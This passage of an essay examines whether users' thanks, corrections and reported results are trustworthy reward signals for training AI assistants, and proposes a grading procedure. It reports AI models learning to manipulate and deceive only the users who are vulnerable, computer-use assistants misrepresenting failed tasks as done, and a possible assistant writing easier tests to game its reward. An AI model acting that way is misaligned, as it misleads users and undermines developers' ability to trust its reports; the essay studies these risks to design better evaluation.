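Researchers often train models with simulated users because real users are expensive and an unfinished model might harm them. In an early study using such a simulation, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) found that models reliably learned manipulation and deception when these earned good feedback. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else. A developer who read a random sample of those conversations could easily miss the problem.

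In a later test with real people, Han and colleagues found milder effects, mostly cheerfulness and unnecessary goodbyes. But they also rewarded their chatbot for helpfulness and safety, and they didn't report checking whether it manipulated a small group of users. The two results are compatible, because the simulation shows what a model can learn if users reward it for manipulation but doesn't measure how often real users would.

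Simulated users can also be too easy to please. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) note in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* that language models asked to play a user tend to be overly cooperative and to write unusually well-organised messages. They trained one assistant with such a simulator and another with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages in WildChat. Then 283 people compared the two assistants.

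People preferred the first assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time, no better than chance, although its reward had risen during training. They preferred the second to the untrained one 58% of the time. Giving the role-playing simulator real opening messages and traits such as impatience helped on an automatic benchmark, but didn't close the gap. Using a larger model to play the user helped only a little more.

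The reward in this experiment came from model judges that read the whole conversation, so Suh and colleagues did not test using a simulated user's thanks as the reward. They also did not measure whether simulated users say thanks more often than people do, though that seems likely given how cooperative simulated users are.

Simulated users could say thanks more often than real users without making thanks weaker evidence of help. If they said thanks after 60% of helpful replies and 40% of unhelpful ones, the likelihood ratio would still be 1.5, the same as for the real users in the invented example. But if they said thanks almost as often after unhelpful replies as after helpful ones, at rates of 80% and 90%, the ratio would be about 1.1, and the assistant would lose very little reward by failing to help.

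*RLVER* (2025) describes training an assistant with rewards based on a simulated user's emotion scores. The paper reports that a medium-sized model trained this way matched leading commercial models on the Sentient Benchmark, a test of empathy in conversation, and kept its general reasoning ability. It calls the emotion rewards "verifiable", but there is no real person to check the scores against, so the simulator can at best be consistent about what its imagined user would feel.

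Nothing happens to a simulated user after the conversation, either, unless someone scripts it. If a simulated woman asks about a mole and feels relieved, her emotion score goes up, and no later melanoma diagnosis lowers it. Training on her relief could teach an assistant to comfort people well, which is useful when the comfort is justified, but it would not reward the assistant for checking whether it is.

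### Asking again once the outcome is known

*RLHS* (2025) tries to account for later outcomes through reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which the people or models who give feedback first see a simulated outcome of the advice. Suppose an assistant wrongly tells a shopper that a laptop can handle video editing. The shopper is pleased at first but not after reading about a simulated week of crashes, so the assistant loses its reward.

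*RLHS* reports that this made the assistant significantly more useful than training on immediate feedback did, both in three kinds of simulated advice task and in experiments with people, while users remained highly satisfied. This suggests that a developer can make an assistant's advice more useful while keeping users satisfied.

The method depends on how accurate the simulated outcomes are. Suppose that 90% of people approve of advice after seeing a good outcome and 10% after seeing a bad one. If the simulation is always right, approval has a likelihood ratio of 9. If it shows the wrong outcome one time in five, people approve of 74% of the good advice and 26% of the bad, and the ratio falls to about 2.8. That is still much better than 1.5. But if the simulation were based on the assistant's claim that the mole was harmless, it would produce more relief whether or not the claim was true.

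To avoid this, a developer could build training conversations around photographs of lesions that have a laboratory diagnosis, and base the simulated outcome on the diagnosis. But the developer could then also reward correct answers directly, as Wen and colleagues did in the experiment described earlier. Hindsight feedback adds most when the developer knows the facts but not how much people mind the consequences. For example, some patients would accept an unnecessary biopsy to avoid a small risk of a missed cancer, and others would not. *RLHS* also predicts that a single simulated outcome won't be enough when consequences unfold over several stages.

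Developers could instead wait for real outcomes, which is closer to OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction. But outcomes are slow to arrive and hard to trace back to one reply. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user still uses the product, are much harder to predict than hearts. A later rating also helps only if the user has found out by then what happened, and someone persuaded of a conspiracy theory may never find out.

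## When expressed satisfaction carries information

Some reactions are strong evidence that a conversation helped. A user who writes "I ran it and every test passes" has checked the assistant's work instead of relying on the assistant's account of it, and few users would write that if the program were broken.

### Three reactions compared

Suppose again that 70% of conversations help the user. The rates below are invented, and each user gives at most one of the first three reactions.

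| Reaction | Helped users | Unhelped users | Likelihood ratio | Chance the user was helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thank you" and nothing else | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 78% |
| "I ran it and every test passes" | 20% | 1% | 20 | 98% |
| "No, that is wrong" | 3% | 20% | 0.15 | 26% |
| None of these | 47% | 59% | 0.8 | 65% |

Helped users report passing tests less often than they say thanks, but the report is more informative because unhelped users almost never make it. If 4% of unhelped users made it instead of 1%, the ratio would fall to 5 and the probability to 92%. The result therefore depends heavily on how often unhelped users make this rare report, which a developer is unlikely to know without following up with users.

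"No, that is wrong" changes the probability that the user was helped far more than thanks do. The 3% of helped users who write it are mistaken, like the student who rejected correct advice about overfitting. An assistant that often has to correct its users would get more of these mistaken objections. If 15% of helped users objected, an objection would lower the probability only to 64%.

### What makes a reaction informative

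Expressed satisfaction is more informative when the user reports a specific result, such as tests passing, because the result depends on something outside the conversation, in this case the code. A simple "thank you" also depends on the user's manners and on how confident the reply sounded. Tests may still be too easy to pass, especially if the assistant wrote them.

The user may also be repeating what the assistant told them, especially when the assistant acts on their behalf. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested assistants that operate a computer for simulated users. Some failed tasks seemed done because the assistant had misrepresented the outcome. Simulated users could also be dissatisfied with completed work. One asked for a simple dinner from a shop's buy-one-get-one offers, and the assistant suggested pork chops or steak with bacon or sausage. The suggestion met three of the four grading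 criteria, but the user rated it 2 out of 5.

A user's reaction is more informative after they have tried the advice and had a chance to see whether it works, for example when they regret a message they sent on the assistant's advice. Even then, the user may have followed the advice badly or may be judging it too early, such as three days into a diet.

Users who get further through a task tend to give higher ratings, but the correlation is weak. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) compared 39 features of about 5,000 conversations with users' ratings. The strongest positive correlation was with progress through the task (0.26), followed by starting and completing a task (0.24).

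A user who can judge the subject is more likely to notice a wrong answer, but a grader usually has only the user's word that they can ("I'm a nurse, and this is right"). Experience with chatbots is not a good sign of that ability either. In *Mind the Style* (2026), people who used chatbots more often were less likely to succeed at the task but more satisfied with the interaction. Success did not significantly predict satisfaction, though the study measured satisfaction by survey and its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest effect.

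Unprompted remarks are more informative than answers to "Does that help?", but users can still make them with an ulterior motive, such as encouraging a model to break its safety rules.

Thanks for an unwelcome answer are informative because they weren't prompted by good news or flattery, two common causes of thanks. Suppose an assistant tells a woman that her café would lose money, and she replies, "Not what I hoped, but thank you, I'd forgotten the rent." She has also named the point that persuaded her, so a grader can check whether the rent was missing from her plan.

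Such thanks don't show that the bad news was true. If the assistant had told the woman that her mole looked like a melanoma, she might have thanked it as readily for a false alarm as for a correct warning. Some people thank their critics because they think they ought to. If a developer rewarded this kind of thanks, the assistant could learn to find fault where there was none.

### How much a correction adds

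The best evidence that users have information a model lacks comes from their corrections. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya et al.) tests whether a correction helps a model repair a faulty reply, and whether a model acting as judge can recognise the repair.

The study began with 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and replies from a strong model. Another model wrote four faulty versions of each reply, 2,000 in all, each with a different kind of error: reversed cause and effect, a missing crucial detail, a swapped name or number, or reversed logic. For example, a command to delete inactive accounts from a database could lose the condition that limited it to inactive ones, so that it deleted every account. The model that planted the errors also wrote a short complaint for each, of the kind a user might type.

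Two models, the larger Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B, then revised each reply, once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision had fixed the fault. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint and chose the better one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. They kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan, the complaint is about that user's preferences rather than an error. A model classified just under half of the complaints as general enough to keep.

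The last column of the table covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault and the other did not.

| Replies | Model revising them | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with it | Judge preferred the fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 55% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 81% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
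| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

(The figures for planted errors come from the paper's tables. Its running text gives lower ones for Qwen3-8B.)

Complaints increased the share of faults fixed in every row, but the judge often did not rate the fixed version as better. When Gemini fixed a fault in a real reply, the judge preferred the unfixed version 63% of the time.

Part of the explanation seems to be that models have trouble judging faults they can't fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed one 88% of the time for faults it could repair without the complaint, and 72% of the time for faults it needed the complaint to repair. Revisions made without a complaint also changed style more and content less, and the judge seemed to favour stylistic changes.

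Qwen fixed more of the planted errors when the complaint was more specific. It fixed 49% with no complaint, about 60% when told only that the reply was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it.

The planted errors give stronger evidence than the real conversations. Every complaint about a planted error was correct, because the model that wrote the complaint had also made the error. Real users are sometimes mistaken, and in their conversations "fixed" meant only that the revision had addressed the complaint. A revision written with the complaint in view would do better on that measure even if the user was wrong, and a judge that preferred the other version would then be right. The measure was also less reliable on real conversations, where its agreement with a human check had a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 for planted errors.

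Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered out positive feedback, so their findings don't apply to thanks. They were studying repairs, and a satisfied user gives a model nothing to repair. Their category for positive feedback included both "Great, thanks" and "That worked", so a study that kept this category would still need to separate courtesy from reported results.

### Corrections as training data

A correction can help a model fix one reply without making the model better in general. In the study of WildChat and LMSYS described earlier, Liu and colleagues also trained two small models on users' feedback, with mixed results. A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote new replies to requests whose original replies had drawn complaints. It wrote one set from the request, the original reply and the complaint, and another from the request alone. The small models learned to imitate these replies.

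Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler method that encouraged replies users had praised and discouraged those they had criticised. The table shows the results for WildChat. MT-Bench contains short questions, while WildBench contains longer, more complex ones. Higher scores are better.

| What the model learned from | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
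|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticised replies | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New replies to criticised requests, without the complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies to criticised requests, with the complaint | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Using the user's complaint gave the best results on short questions but did worse than ignoring it on long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

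Only the second row uses praise, and it combines praise with criticism, so we can't tell what praise contributed on its own. For Mistral, the method improved on no extra training but was much worse than imitating GPT-4o-mini. For Vicuna, it made little difference on short questions and slightly lowered the score on long ones. With LMSYS data, it barely helped either model.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies undervalued feedback because they used models to judge the results. GPT-4 scored both of Liu and colleagues' benchmarks, so some of the losses could be scoring errors. Jin and colleagues, whose method also learned from corrections, found gains on reasoning problems with known answers, which fits this view.

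The two studies also asked different questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed complaints about personal preference and measured whether a correction repaired the reply it was about. Liu and colleagues kept those complaints and measured performance on unrelated requests. If a user complains that a recipe should have been vegan, the complaint is useful for revising that recipe but harmful if the model learns to make every recipe vegan. The first question matters more for a grader, because the grader is judging the reply that the user complained about.

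### Words in the chat and separate outcomes

Testing how well users' words predict an outcome requires a separate measure of that outcome. *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations* (Althoff, Clark and Leskovec, 2016) used data from a crisis counselling service that works by text message. After each conversation, the service asked, "How are you feeling now? Better, same, or worse?" Of the 80,885 conversations with human counsellors, 15,555 (19%) had an answer.

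In counselling conversations, people who later said they felt better had used more positive words than the others, and the gap grew as the conversations went on. But positive words also increased sharply at the end for both groups, which Althoff and colleagues attribute to the custom of thanking a counsellor even when one doesn't feel better. The change in tone over a whole conversation may therefore be more informative than how it ends.

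Some of the positive language may also have echoed the counsellor's, since texters were slightly more likely to use positive words if the counsellor had just used some. A relentlessly cheerful assistant could draw cheerful messages from its users in the same way.

Althoff and colleagues then trained a statistical model to predict the answers using both people's words from the first 80% of a conversation. Given one conversation that ended with "better" and one that didn't, the model ranked the first higher about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the texters' words, this fell to 65%, so those words improved the prediction.

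The model classified 68.7% of whole conversations correctly from the counsellors' messages alone, in a set where half the texters felt better. If it was equally accurate for texters who felt better and those who didn't, a prediction of "better" had a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. That would raise a 70% chance that a texter felt better to about 84%. The counsellors' closing remarks, such as "I'm glad you feel better", probably contributed to the model's accuracy.

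The outcome was how people felt soon afterwards, which may differ from how they were a month later. The 19% who answered may also have been unusual. The prediction used many features at once, so it doesn't test thanks alone.

In customer support, the tone of a chat can improve more than the results do. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents at a software company as some of them gained access to an AI tool that suggested replies. Customers' messages to agents with the tool became markedly more positive, and fewer customers asked for a manager. But the share of problems solved rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, an increase that could be due to chance, and customers' survey scores hardly changed.

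Customers' tone would have led a developer to report a clear success, even though the surveys showed no effect. The tone may still have reflected a real benefit, since chats became almost four minutes shorter on average and customers may have been pleased to get help sooner. One alternative analysis by Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a significant rise in the share of problems solved. But they compared monthly averages for each agent, so their results can't show whether customers who sounded happier were more likely to have had their problems solved.

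Potteiger (2026), in *What sentiment analysis can't see*, had GPT-5.4 read 70,450 support chats from an online fundraising platform, label the customer's tone in each, and separately estimate the customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Customers had rated 3,911 of the chats themselves. In those chats, their ratings had a correlation of 0.36 with tone and 0.47 with the satisfaction estimate.

Polite customers were one source of error. One wrote a few civil messages about a refund and ended with thanks, but then gave the lowest rating, a 1, and called the process "too convoluted". Another courteous customer, who had been charged twice for a donation, also gave a 1 and called the experience "a definite run around".

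Predictions of low satisfaction were quite informative. About 9% of customers gave a rating of 3 or less. Among chats where the model predicted low satisfaction, 51% had such a rating, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. Among chats labelled negative in tone, the share was 29% and the ratio about 4. But each method missed around 70% of the customers who gave low ratings. Potteiger labelled the chats with his own company's platform. He compared the labels with approval ratings, so the study doesn't show who was helped.

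### A grading procedure

A developer could combine these findings into a procedure that uses what users report without crediting the assistant for their politeness. The grader first scores each reply with the transcript cut off before the user's reaction, as in the masked version described earlier. Each score should be the probability of a specified benefit, such as the task being complete or a claim being true.

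Next, the grader reads the user's later messages and labels each reaction. A single message can contain several reactions. For example, "Thanks, that fixed the build, but now the login page is blank" contains a courtesy and two results.

| Type of reaction | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy or praise | "Thank you, you're brilliant" | None |
| Agreement | "That makes sense" | None |
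| Feeling | "Such a relief" | None, unless the grader is scoring how the user felt |
| Intention | "I'll try that tonight" | None, but a reason to follow up |
| Reported result | "It crashes on empty files" | Raises or lowers it |
| Correction that names a fault | "The limit is 30 days, not 60" | Lowers it if the grader can confirm the fault |
| Bare objection | "No, that's wrong" | None until the grader has checked the reply again |

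This labelling should be easier than judging satisfaction. When two members of Liu's team sorted users' messages into six categories, their agreement (kappa) was 0.60, compared with 0.20 for the annotators in the ChatGPT study. The labelling may be harder for models. GPT-4o-mini chose the right category only 49% of the time, though newer models would probably do better.

Only specific reports change the score. The grader treats its masked score as the prior probability and updates it with the likelihood ratio for that type of report.

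Ignoring thanks discards a little information, but a developer loses less this way than by rewarding an assistant for collecting them.

Bare objections had a strong ratio in the invented example, but they need different treatment because an assistant that is right to disagree with its users will receive many of them. If each one automatically lowered the score, the assistant would score higher by giving in. Rechecking the reply lets the objection affect the score without determining it.

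When the grader can't confirm a specific correction, it should answer "cannot tell" instead of treating the user as wrong. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' judge often preferred an unfixed reply, so a model's failure to find a fault is weak evidence that there isn't one.

A grader should also answer "cannot tell", rather than give a middling score, when the outcome depends on facts missing from the transcript. Potteiger notes that when GPT-5.4 estimated a customer's satisfaction as 3 out of 5, this often meant the model had too little evidence, not that the customer had mixed feelings. A developer should therefore report how many conversations the grader couldn't score and leave them out of the average.

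Finally, the developer needs conversations with follow-up measures to find out how well the scores and reactions indicate that users were helped. Potteiger's study illustrates such a check, although it uses customer ratings instead of follow-up measures. Customers gave low ratings to about 3% of the chats where the model estimated satisfaction at 5, about 20% at 4, about 54% at 2, and about 86% at 1. A developer can use a table like this to interpret an estimate for a chat that nobody rated.

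Automatic scores and outcomes can also move by very different amounts. In live tests reported in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), the best version of an agent that helps people with overdue loans raised the customer survey score by 40 percentage points, while the failure rate recorded by the automatic evaluators fell by only 3.5. Nobody could have worked out the size of one improvement from the other.

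The follow-up sample should be large, and it should be random because users who come back on their own are likely to be unusual. Suppose a developer follows up 1,000 conversations and finds that 300 didn't help, and that three of those contain a report of success. The best estimate of how often unhelped users report success is then 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. If 20% of helped users report success, the likelihood ratio could be between about 7 and 100. Even a ratio of 7 would make these reports much stronger evidence than thanks, which has a ratio of 1.5.

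The developer should measure these ratios among conversations with similar masked scores. For example, if the grader has already run the same tests as the user, the user's report that the tests pass adds almost no information.

### The mole and a coding chat

In the mole conversation, the grader first reads only the photograph, the question and the reply that the mole is harmless. It can't establish whether the mole is harmless, so it answers "cannot tell" on whether the belief is true, but it can still assess the advice. The reply gives flat reassurance from a photograph, without asking whether the mole has changed or suggesting that a doctor look at it. That is poor advice given how often models miss melanomas, so the grader can give it a low score even though the mole is probably benign.

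The grader then reads "thank you, such a relief" and labels the thanks a courtesy and the relief a feeling, neither of which changes the score. If the developer also wants to know whether the conversation comforted her, the grader can record separately that it did.

Six weeks later the woman might write, "The dermatologist removed it and the lab says it's benign." She is reporting a specific test result, so the grader can now mark the original claim as almost certainly true. The score for the advice should stay low, because the assistant was right by luck. If the lab had found a melanoma, the grader would mark the claim as false despite her earlier thanks.

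Suppose a user asks for a function that calculates when subscriptions expire. The grader reads the code and gives it a 60% chance of working, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The user writes "thanks!", and the estimate stays at 60%. Then the user writes "I ran it and every test passes". If that message has a likelihood ratio of 20, a number invented for this example, the odds rise to 30 to 1 and the probability to about 97%.

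The next day the user returns and writes, "It fails for anyone who joined on 29 February." This outweighs the earlier report, since the tests may not have covered that date. The grader should run the function on that date if it can. If the function fails, the grader marks the task incomplete, even if the user thanked the assistant warmly.

If the grader can run the code and tests from the start, it should do so and rely less on the user's report. That report is most useful when the program depends on something the grader can't access, such as a company's private database.

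### Costs and gaps

This procedure takes more work than counting thanks. The grader has to read each conversation at least twice, and following up with users takes time and money. Linking a dermatologist's result to a conversation from six weeks earlier also requires keeping a record of the user's health, which many users would reasonably refuse.

A grader that relies on specific results will also leave many conversations without a definite score. Programming produces such results within minutes, but a talk about grief may never produce any. A developer who improved an assistant only where the grader could give a definite score might neglect the conversations in which people are most vulnerable. Long-term trials would have to measure the missing outcomes, because a grader can't find them by reading the transcript differently.

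Hiding a user's reactions from the grader is a mistake when the user is the authority on the question, as with matters of taste. The simulated shopper who wanted a simple dinner was entitled to dislike the suggestions, however the reply scored on the other criteria. In such cases a complaint is direct evidence that the reply failed that user, and the grader should count it.

The studies support parts of this procedure, but none tests it as a whole. If a developer used its scores as a training reward, an assistant rewarded for reports of passing tests could learn to write easier tests, or to ask users to run only the ones it expects to pass. The developer would have to measure the likelihood ratios again after each round of training, using outcomes that were not used in the reward.
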